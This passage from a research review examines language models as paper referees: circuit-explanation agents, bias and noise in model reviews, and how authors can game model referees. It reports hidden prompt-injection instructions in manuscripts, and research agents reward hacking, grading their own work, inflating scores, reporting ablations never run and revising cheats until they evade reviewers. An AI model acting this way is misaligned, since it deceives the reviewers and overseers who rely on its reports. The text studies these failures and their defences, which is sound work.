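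In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Suppose a network reads "a x", for which the right fractions are 0 and 1/2. During training, the researchers patch in the marking component's activations from "x x". The same change would make the program output 1 and 1, so they penalise the network for any other answer. They also patch components outside the circuit and penalise any change from 0 and 1/2. Without this second penalty, those components still affected the output.

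The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network, but the known circuit may still be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit mattered. When they replaced activations with zeros, other components mattered too. The second result may be an artifact of zeroing, which pushes a network into unusual states. Each network also performs only one small task, so success on these networks doesn't guarantee success on a large language model.

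### Right explanations without the right tests

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) used 84 of these networks to test agents on 163 components. Each agent observed a component, proposed a hypothesis and tested it with an intervention, in up to three attempts. It then gave the component one of five role labels, described it and inferred the network's overall task. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and the lower score counted.

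| Model running the agent | Right label | Description quality (0–1) | Right task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look. Two of the labels apply only to attention heads and three only to feed-forward blocks, and always choosing the most common label for each type would give the right answer for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The description scores are more informative, and even the best models averaged only slightly above the score for a partly correct description.

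The agents struggled most with testing their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were weaker.

Yet the agent still identified most tasks correctly without running the tests. When the researchers removed the validation stage, its accuracy fell from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4, from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 83% to 69% with Gemini. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without imposing these stages. It identified the overall task as often as the structured agent did, but ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

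Testing models on networks with unpublished circuits prevents them from remembering the answer, but they can still guess it. A referee that checked only whether Claude Code's answer was right would have approved many explanations that lacked causal evidence.

The researchers also tested the models on Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, using ten components involved in adding three numbers. The analysis of that circuit appeared after the tested models' reported training cut-offs, so memory was less likely to help. The researchers determined the reference roles through their own interventions, and deliberately included components that look important under the logit lens but have little causal effect. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's. Gemini had written some of the best descriptions for the small networks, but here it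 often treated a suggestive logit-lens result as proof of causation.

Human disagreement may be the most useful result for anyone building a test for model referees. Two graduate students who rated a sample of the agents' work agreed closely on whether a description was correct (kappa 0.83), but much less on whether a planned experiment would properly test the hypothesis (0.37). A referee has to answer the second question, and knowing the circuit isn't enough to answer it.

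One agent studying the fraction-of-"x" network wrote that the averaging head attends mostly to "x" tokens, when it attends equally to all tokens. One proposed test was to replace the head's output with an average and see whether the fractions changed. They would change under either attention pattern, so the test shows that the head matters but not how it works. Researchers could identify such tests without asking for anyone's opinion by building two networks, one with each attention pattern, and running the same experiment on both. If the results don't differ, a good referee should say that the experiment can't support the claim, even when the claim is true.

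## Does the way a paper is presented change the verdict?

Two teams could run the same experiment on the same attention heads, and one might write that "the circuit computes the answer" while the other writes that "ablating these heads lowers accuracy". A referee may object to the first description but should judge the experiment the same way in both papers. Researchers test whether models do this by changing a paper's wording, or the names on it, while keeping the science the same. Most of these tests use papers from across machine learning, and none covers interpretability papers separately.

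A bias shifts scores in one direction, for example when a model favours confident writing. Noise makes a model give different answers when it reads the same paper again. To measure a bias, one first has to know how much noise there is.

### The same paper, ten times

In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a study in which models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news article on the study, that GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. The share was in the low thirties for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The headline has the figure backwards, since GPT-6 Sol's score drifted for the other 43.5%.

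Requiring ten identical scores is a strict standard. If all papers were alike and the runs were independent, a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would give it ten times in a row for only 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 57% of papers. The scores also varied little, with all ten within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. A one-point change matters mainly for papers near the acceptance threshold. Consistency is also weak evidence that the scores are good, because a model that gave every paper a 7 would be perfectly consistent.

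A new version of a model can change many scores at once. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave 24 papers a median percentile of 65, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them a median of 56.5. But some changes to the input made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 gave all 24 papers the same rating when it also got the references and appendices.

### Confident and hedged writing

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran a controlled test of wording. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, in a more confident style and a more hedged one. It was told not to change the evidence, scope or meaning. Six models then reviewed each version separately on a scale from 1 to 10, and a score above 4.5 counted as an acceptance.

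| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged | Spread between repeated reviews (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
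| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

All six models favoured the confident version. Sonnet and Gemini Flash changed their decision on about the same share of papers (24% and 25%). Nearly all of Sonnet's changes favoured the confident wording, so they were mostly bias. Gemini Flash's changes went in both directions, so they were mostly noise. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision because they scored nearly everything far above the threshold.

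Sonnet also agreed with human reviewers more closely than any other model in the test. So a conference that chose its model referee by agreement with humans could end up with a strongly biased one.

There is stronger evidence that the models penalize hedging than that they reward confidence. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges ("may", "suggests") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged papers significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident ones significantly above. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models tested this way, while removing words like "clearly" had a significant effect only on Sonnet.

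Part of the penalty may be reasonable. In a sample rewrite of a passage from the researchers' own paper, "evaluate" became "attempt to assess", and a reader could fairly wonder whether the assessment succeeded. The rewrites hedged descriptions of what authors did as well as their conclusions, and these are different kinds of hedging.

The same team also compared wording typical of native and non-native English writers, without adding grammatical errors, and found that it made little difference. To check whether the test could detect a strong preference, they told the reviewers to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher for 27% of papers and the non-native version higher for 4%.

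### Emphasis and scope

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested which aspects of presentation affect AI reviewers' ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 papers along six dimensions, in both directions, and five models reviewed the rewritten versions. The table shows the average change in overall rating from the original paper.

| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
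|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertive or cautious claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Broad or narrow scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal or plain technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated or simple vocabulary | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The framing of a paper's results, novelty and scope changed the scores enough to matter, while fancy vocabulary had almost no effect. The share of reviews at or above a weak accept was 13 percentage points higher with the stronger framing of the evidence than with the weaker one.

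Telling the models not to reward presentation didn't reduce its effect on their scores. A strict prompt asked for concrete evidence behind high ratings and told the models not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between the two framings of the evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

These rewrites were freer than those in the hedging study. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the presentation of results, and the automatic checks covered only things like citations, labels and code, so some versions may differ in substance. Reactions also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to mark down GPT-5.5's rewrites even when they made the paper sound stronger.

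Li and colleagues also found that papers with a low first score tended to score higher after rewriting, while those with a high first score tended to score lower. At least some of this is probably noise, because if a model happens to score a paper unusually low, the paper's next score will usually be higher even if the text is unchanged.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers call it spin when authors make a treatment sound better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcomes. Each abstract came in a spun version and a neutral one. For one trial, the spun version concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective".

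In an earlier study, human experts who read the same pairs of abstracts rated the treatment's likely benefit 0.71 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the abstract contained spin. Every model's ratings shifted by more than that. When three of the models rated plain-language summaries of the abstracts, they scored the summaries of spun abstracts 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, so summarising had not removed the spin.

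The models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, but spin still swayed it more than it swayed the experts. Yun and colleagues reduced the effect with better prompts.

However, the neutral abstracts differed in more than wording. In the example above, the neutral version also reported the death rates and another outcome that showed no difference. Those facts may explain some of the shift, although the human experts saw them too. The models are also old now, and they read only abstracts, while a referee would have the full results.

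### Names and figures

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, varied the authors' names and the figures in 165 ICLR 2026 submissions and collected 9,900 reviews from two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Each paper appeared in three author versions, with no authors, with authors from highly ranked departments, and with authors from invented institutions that sounded small.

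The names barely changed the scores. Qwen's average was 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral's scores were just as close. Neither kind of affiliation significantly changed how many planted errors the models found.

This is only modest evidence of fairness, because the scores hardly varied with quality either. Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to the clear rejections, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. Given only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Shen et al. (2026) also found little affiliation bias in open models reviewing medical research, but those models were too inaccurate to review on their own. Two earlier studies, however, found that models rate identical manuscripts higher when the authors come from prestigious institutions. The bias may depend on the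 model, and a conference can avoid it by hiding authors' names.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, including numbers that contradicted a table, reversed conclusions and descriptions that didn't match a figure. The papers still contained the evidence a careful reader would need to find each error. The models caught 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy "degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show it improving. Newer models find far more planted errors, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current model would miss.

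Figures made the reviews worse. With figures, Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2, but both models found fewer errors. Neither model reliably caught any of the nine errors for which the figure was the only evidence. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received. This is a concern for interpretability, where much of the evidence appears in heatmaps and attention patterns. The test is worth repeating with current models.

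Acting as editor, Qwen read each paper with its pair of reviews and decided whether to accept the paper. It agreed with the conference 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Nearly all the averages were around 7, so that rule would accept almost every paper. The 60.6% equals 100 out of 165, so it may be the share of papers in the sample that the conference had accepted.

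### Disclosing an AI agent

From 2027, ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only this statement in 150 submissions and had six AI reviewers rate each version twice. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research feedback did not significantly change the ratings compared with saying that the authors had used no AI.

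Another version included a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step. When the reviewers gave only a rating, this statement lowered Gemini 4 Argon's rating by 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.19. The ratings from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change significantly. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything.

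Leysen and colleagues tested whether this would change decisions by simulating a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers. They changed the statement in one accepted paper at a time and checked whether that paper would now be rejected. As a control, they used the second review of the unchanged paper to measure how many rejections come from noise alone. Disclosing the agent raised the rejection rate above this control by 16 percentage points with Argon and 18 with Sonnet.

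Some AI agents have reported ablation studies they never ran, so referees have a reason to check their work more carefully. But these reviewers lowered the score without checking the code or data. That gives authors a reason to understate what the agent did, and it doesn't help find the studies that are wrong.

### What averaging can repair

Suppose a model would give a plainly written paper an average score of $\mu$, the presentation adds a bias $b$, and each run adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ reviews is then

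$$\bar{s} = \mu + b + \bar{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{where } \bar{\varepsilon} \text{ has standard deviation } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging reviews reduces the noise but not the bias. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the noise was about 0.49 points, and averaging ten reviews would reduce it to 0.15. The model would still score the confident papers about 0.4 points higher on average than the hedged ones.

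With more reviews per paper, the bias can affect more decisions. If confident wording added 0.4 points to every paper's score, and scores could take any value, the confident version would score higher than the hedged one about 72% of the time with one review each and about 97% of the time with ten.

Jev, one of the reviewers in the disclosure study, shows how this could happen. It is a model that gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing a review. If a conference used Jev's most likely rating, disclosing an agent would lead to 13 percentage points more rejections than noise alone. If it used the expected rating, which the average of many random draws from those probabilities would approach, the figure would be 77. The expected rating fell for 144 of the 150 papers, and because it can take many more values than the six on the form, even small drops pushed many papers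 below the cut-off.

A majority vote over repeated runs also removes little noise when a model is already consistent. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), voting over ten runs improved average accuracy by less than 0.003 on both tasks tested.

Averaging scores from different reviewers can help more, because some of their errors cancel out. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) estimates that the reliability of human scores at ICLR 2025 was 0.33 for one reviewer and 0.66 for the average of about four. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share. All six models in the hedging study were biased toward confident writing, so their average would be too.

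The better remedy for a bias is to remove its cause. A conference can hide the authors' names and the AI-use statement from a model referee, but it can't hide the wording of the claims.

### One ablation, two descriptions

Wording is a harder problem in interpretability because it can change the claim itself. Suppose researchers ablate six attention heads and accuracy falls. They could write only that ablating these heads lowers accuracy, or they could write that the heads compute the answer. A good referee would ask for more evidence for the second claim but give the experiment the same mark for soundness either way.

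A model referee may mark down papers that follow the checklist from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues. Authors who follow it will write more narrowly, and the models that Li and colleagues tested took off 0.29 points on average for narrower framing.

Neither of the two wording studies rewrote causal claims as correlational ones. Dycke and Gurevych came closer when they turned correlational findings into causal claims in AI papers, and the model reviews on average didn't react. To test this for interpretability, researchers could vary the wording and the evidence separately:

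| Evidence | "Ablating these heads lowers accuracy" | "These heads compute the answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the six heads only | Claim fits | Claim goes too far |
| Also patching in both directions, random sets of heads, and tests of what each head does | Claim fits | Claim has much better support |

A referee that weighs the evidence would object mainly to the top right version, while one that rewards confidence would score the right-hand column higher in both rows. Each version would need several reviews, so that random variation isn't mistaken for a preference. The referee should also rate the experiment and the claim separately, because a low overall score for the top right version could mean either that the model caught the overclaim or that it wrongly decided the experiment was bad.

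## How could authors game a model referee?

Some model referees favour confident wording even when nobody is trying to influence them. An author who knows a model will judge the paper can also tailor the writing to the model. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this on machine learning papers and on the work of research agents, but apparently not on interpretability papers specifically.

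### Instructions hidden in the manuscript

A PDF can contain text that readers don't see but that software extracts with everything else. A language model can't reliably tell such text from its user's request, so it may follow an instruction the author hid there. Authors have tried this. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a report in *Nature* about manuscripts that contained hidden requests for favourable reviews.

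In one study, GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers from two machine learning conferences, with and without a hidden request for a positive review. The request raised the average score from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10 but barely changed which strengths and weaknesses the reviews listed. More targeted instructions had a larger effect. When an instruction was designed to get a perfect score, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30% of cases, although it had never given one otherwise. The older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 in nearly 57% of cases.

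*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026), by much of the same team, compared 12 models on 898 papers. The researchers hid one general instruction in each paper and looked at the papers that a model had scored below 8 without the instruction. The table shows some of the results for ICLR 2025.

| Model | Papers scored below 8 at first | Of these, score rose | Of these, score reached 8 or more |
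|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.3% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |

The GPT-5 family and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the hardest to influence, and some of their small increases may just be variation between two reviews of the same paper. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than GPT-5-mini but much easier to influence, so authors and editors can't assume that a newer model is safer. Gemini 3 Flash had already given a score of 8 or more to 87% of the sample, so its last figure covers only about 40 papers. An editor using it to screen submissions would have let most of these papers through without any hidden text.

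A low rate in this table doesn't prove that a model is safe. When the researchers tried other instructions on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording made more difference than anything else they varied. GPT-5-mini looks fairly resistant here, but the targeted instructions in the earlier study worked on it much more often. One model's rate can also vary widely between sets of papers. GPT-4o-mini's score rose for 96% of its low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022, but for only 26% of those from ICLR 2025.

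ICLR 2026 classifies hidden instructions in papers as research misconduct, and ICML 2026 and CVPR 2026 (a computer vision conference) can reject such papers without review.

### Writing for the referee's tastes

An author can also influence a model with text that everyone can see. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave language models the source text of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, along with an AI review of each, and asked for rewrites. They used two rewriting models, three reviewing models and four prompts, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Nobody ran a new experiment or checked the rewrites, but scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale.

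*Science News* covered the study under the headline *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026). Fooling the tools did take little effort, but a gain of half a point would matter mostly for papers near the threshold. Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewrites contained more emphatic words and more hedges. Hedges lowered scores in the controlled tests of wording described earlier, so other changes must have outweighed them here. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the results didn't support, which in an interpretability paper could turn an association into a causal claim.

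Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, went further and had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. The papers used different approaches, such as emphasising large gains or appearing statistically rigorous. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The researchers set one pass mark to match ICLR 2025's 32% acceptance rate, and between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed it, depending on the approach. The 82% in the abstract comes from a slightly lower pass mark.

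o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, depending on the approach, but still gave a passing score to between a quarter and a half of the papers it flagged. The reviewer models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones.

Models comparing experiment designs have also mistaken detail, disclosure and common practice for soundness. An author could exploit this by describing a flawed procedure in full and calling it standard. These errors are well documented, but there is not yet direct evidence that authors could use them to get a flawed experiment accepted.

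### Passing a checklist in form only

Authors can learn from a checklist what the referee will check, and they can easily satisfy some items without doing the work behind them. NeurIPS tried a language model assistant for its author checklist in 2024, and according to Baumann and colleagues, the trial showed that the assistant was helpful but could be gamed.

Research agents already produce empty checks without anyone asking them to, such as the circuit validation described earlier, which was bound to pass. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks with ordinary instructions. On open-ended research tasks, the agents exploited the evaluation in 30.5% of cases. One task was to certify how good a model was, and every agent that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. In a second experiment that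 repeated this task but permitted cheating, twelve agents reported a score of about 0.85 for a model that scored 0.46 on data the agents hadn't seen.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a hollow assumptions section would get past a model referee, but it is easy to see how one could. Under the disclosure protocol discussed earlier, authors give a test for each core assumption. Suppose a patching paper claims that its direction carries the network's input. It lists the assumption that the patch doesn't work through a dormant path, and the test it gives is whether the result replicates, which could happen even if the assumption were false.

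In the tiny network described earlier, the dormant path runs through the second hidden unit. The authors patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1, so their claim predicts an output of 3.

| Test | Output if the direction is genuine | Output if it works through the dormant unit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the patch | 3 | 3 |
| Repeat it while holding the second unit at 0 | 3 | 1 |

The first test gives the same result whether or not the assumption is true. A referee that only checks whether the section contains a test would accept either one. An honest author who believes the claim may use the first test without noticing that it can't detect a false assumption.

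### Revising until the paper passes

If authors can run the referee themselves, they can keep whichever version of a paper it scores highest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* by automatically rewording only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text, in 80 rejected conference papers. Half of the papers were written by people and half by AI systems, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed them.

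Researchers tried three styles of rewording, one of which deliberately overclaimed. For about 38% of the papers, at least one style produced a statistically significant increase in the score. Chance alone would produce such an increase for at most about 15% of papers, since each of the three tests had a 5% false-positive rate. Where the rewording worked, it raised the score by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Rewording took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

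Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, even though the experiments hadn't changed. A separate soundness score therefore doesn't protect a gate from this kind of gaming.

The method worked less well on 20 longer papers published in *Nature Communications*. Using the strongest style, it succeeded on 20% of them with Gemini and 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini, and the 5% is no more than chance would give.

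Huang and colleagues told research agents to cheat and avoid detection, then studied how the agents revised their work. Three models reviewed the code and the reported score. In 150 combinations of agent and task, 7 cheats got past the reviewers on the first attempt, and 56 had done so by the fifth. In a subset of 79 combinations, 40.5% got past when the agents saw their own earlier attempts and the reviewers' reasons, compared with 20.3% when the agents were told only that they had failed.

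Gaming could also happen without a dishonest author. Developers train research agents with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that the automated checks that evaluate these agents also supply the training scores, so a cheat they miss corrupts the training. It cites PostTrainBench, a test of agents that train models, whose organisers had to re-audit their leaderboard after agents gamed it. If a developer used a model referee's verdicts as the score, agents could learn to write what the referee accepts, whether or not the science was sound. This is a reasonable prediction from agents' behaviour on other tasks, but these studies don't test it on paper reviews.

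Revising a paper in response to a model's comments is gaming only when it raises the score without strengthening the evidence for the claim. An author who adds a missing control because of AI feedback, such as the feedback ICML 2026 offered before the deadline, has improved the paper.

### Why a fixed gate is easier to exploit

Suppose a flawed paper has a probability $p$ of passing each review, and its author can try $n$ times. If the attempts are independent, the probability of passing at least once is

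$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, about 4% of the remaining cheats got through in each round when the agents received no reasons. At that rate, 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18% would get through within five rounds, which is close to the 20.3% they observed, so repetition alone explains most of that figure. Within fifty rounds, 87% would get through.

A conference can limit how often authors submit, but not how often they test drafts privately if they have access to the same model. A draft that passed in private might still fail the official review, because it may have passed by luck. But if the referee consistently prefers some kinds of wording, the author will have found and kept them. Authors with more money can also keep testing for longer.

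Human referees are harder to practise on than a model, because an author gets only a few reviews per submission, often months apart and from different people. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because reviewers have different expertise and biases, and that a trick which works on one reviewer doesn't automatically work on the next. If thousands of papers go through the same model, one trick can work for many of them.

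People can still game human review. Some researchers have formed collusion rings, secretly agreeing to favour each other's papers, and authors can keep resubmitting a rejected paper elsewhere until it gets lenient reviewers. A human referee may also pass the paper to a model. Baumann and colleagues cite an estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI, so tricks aimed at models can work even where a person is officially responsible for the review.

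### Defences and their limits

**Cleaning the input.** Zhu and colleagues want submission systems to scan for hidden instructions. A venue could also give the model only the text that a person would see on the page. The two benchmarks tested neither defence, and authors could look for ways around a scanner. Cleaning also doesn't prevent manipulation through visible text. Conference rules have the same gap, since Baumann and colleagues note that their rewriting method broke no conference policy.

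A conference can hide or vary the model that referees papers, so that authors can't practise on exactly that one. In the abstract experiment, success rates generally fell when the final review used a different model or prompt, but many rewordings still worked. Huang and colleagues gave the 56 cheats that had passed review to three different models, which also passed 44 of them. Secrecy also makes the referee harder to audit, and Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions so that outsiders can do so. A conference could publish them after making its decisions, but it would then need a different referee the next year.

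Giving authors fewer reasons for the referee's decision might also help, since cheating agents passed about half as often without detailed feedback. But honest authors need those reasons to fix their mistakes.

**Acting on the referee's warnings.** Jiang and colleagues tested adding an integrity check to each review, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, because these figures include the real papers. The researchers recommend that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would prevent a good score from cancelling out a warning, but it could create a lot of work, since o3 with the added check flagged 45% of the real papers as well as 82% of the fabricated ones.

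**Rerunning experiments.** Huang and colleagues' reviewers passed 56 cheats, but only 5 of those also passed when the researchers reran the submitted work on data the agent hadn't seen. Reruns miss other cheats, though. In an earlier round of 505 successful cheats, the rerun missed 38 and the reviewers, who read only the code and score, missed 33. A gate should therefore use both reviewers and reruns. For causal claims, the referee also has to choose a new test, for the reasons given earlier.

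A referee could require authors to state, before running a test, what result would count against their claim. In the tiny network, the authors would predict that the output stays at 3 when the second unit is held at 0, and an output of 1 would refute their claim. The referee can then check whether a rival explanation predicts a different result. If it doesn't, the test can't distinguish the two explanations. Authors could still pick an easy test or run it privately first, so it is safer if the referee chooses some of the tests after the authors submit their code.

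**Human spot checks.** An author can't practise on an expert who checks papers at random. Checking a random tenth of the 936 agent-written studies mentioned earlier, at 2.2 hours each, would take one person about five working weeks. A group that submitted 20 gamed studies would have an 88% chance of having at least one checked, but someone who submitted only one would have a 10% chance. Spot checks therefore work best against people who submit many gamed studies, and only if the expert can recognise the flaw.

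## How do model referees compare with human ones, and what could each be given to do?

A model referee with known weaknesses might still do better than the human referees it would replace. Several studies from 2026 compare the two directly, and their results depend heavily on how each study defined a better review. The studies cover machine learning in general and other sciences, but none looks at interpretability separately.

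### Which reviews do readers prefer?

The result most favourable to models comes from a comparison with unusually good human reviewers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 drafts that researchers had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

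GPT-5.5 first listed the topics relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures wouldn't be judged on its figures. It then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins, and they made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs and also preferred the AI reviews. Because an AI judge might favor AI prose, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a check.

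This result is limited evidence of how models would do at a gate, where a referee has to decide whether a paper meets a standard. rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. That task suits a model well because it can comment on every part of a paper without getting tired. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

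AAAI, a large AI conference, ran a trial in which each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run Python and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

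The organisers asked authors, reviewers and chairs how much they agreed with statements about individual reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. But they also rated AI reviews 0.38 points higher for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 higher for containing technical errors of their own.

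That last finding seems to conflict with King and Worthington's. They used a newer model and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, while the AAAI survey recorded impressions. Either difference could explain the conflict. The survey was also voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

Among the reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. If both groups are right, one human review and one AI review would check a paper better than two reviews of the same kind.

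Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. Their system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It found 76.4% of the errors in correctness and 75.5% of those in evaluations, but only 44.8% of those in significance. The stage that looked specifically at significance had found 53.2%, so the system dropped some of these errors when it compiled its final review.

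Two studies of medical journals seem to disagree on whether humans or AI write better reviews. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles with the human ones. King and Worthington report that the human reviews raised more detailed and varied points of substance. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgement. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written. They gave the AI reviews an average of 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4.

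The two studies measured different things. The cardiology editors scored qualities such as balance, focus and clarity of recommendation, so a review that raised three points well could score higher than one that raised ten unclearly, whereas a count of substantive points would favour the second. Two investigators had also rewritten all the cardiology reviews into one format to hide their origin, which may have removed some differences that readers would normally notice.

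### Do their verdicts match?

The cardiology study mainly compared reviewers' recommendations with the journal's final decision. The AI's recommendation matched the decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts and the human majority's for 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI matched the decision for 75% of the accepted papers and 60% of the rejected ones, compared with 88% and 56% for the humans.

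This test favoured the humans, because the editor had their reviews when making the decision. The AI may also have had an advantage, because it worked in a mode that searches the web and all 40 manuscripts have since been published somewhere, including the 20 that this journal rejected. The later publication of those 20 also shows that a rejection is weak evidence that the science was wrong.

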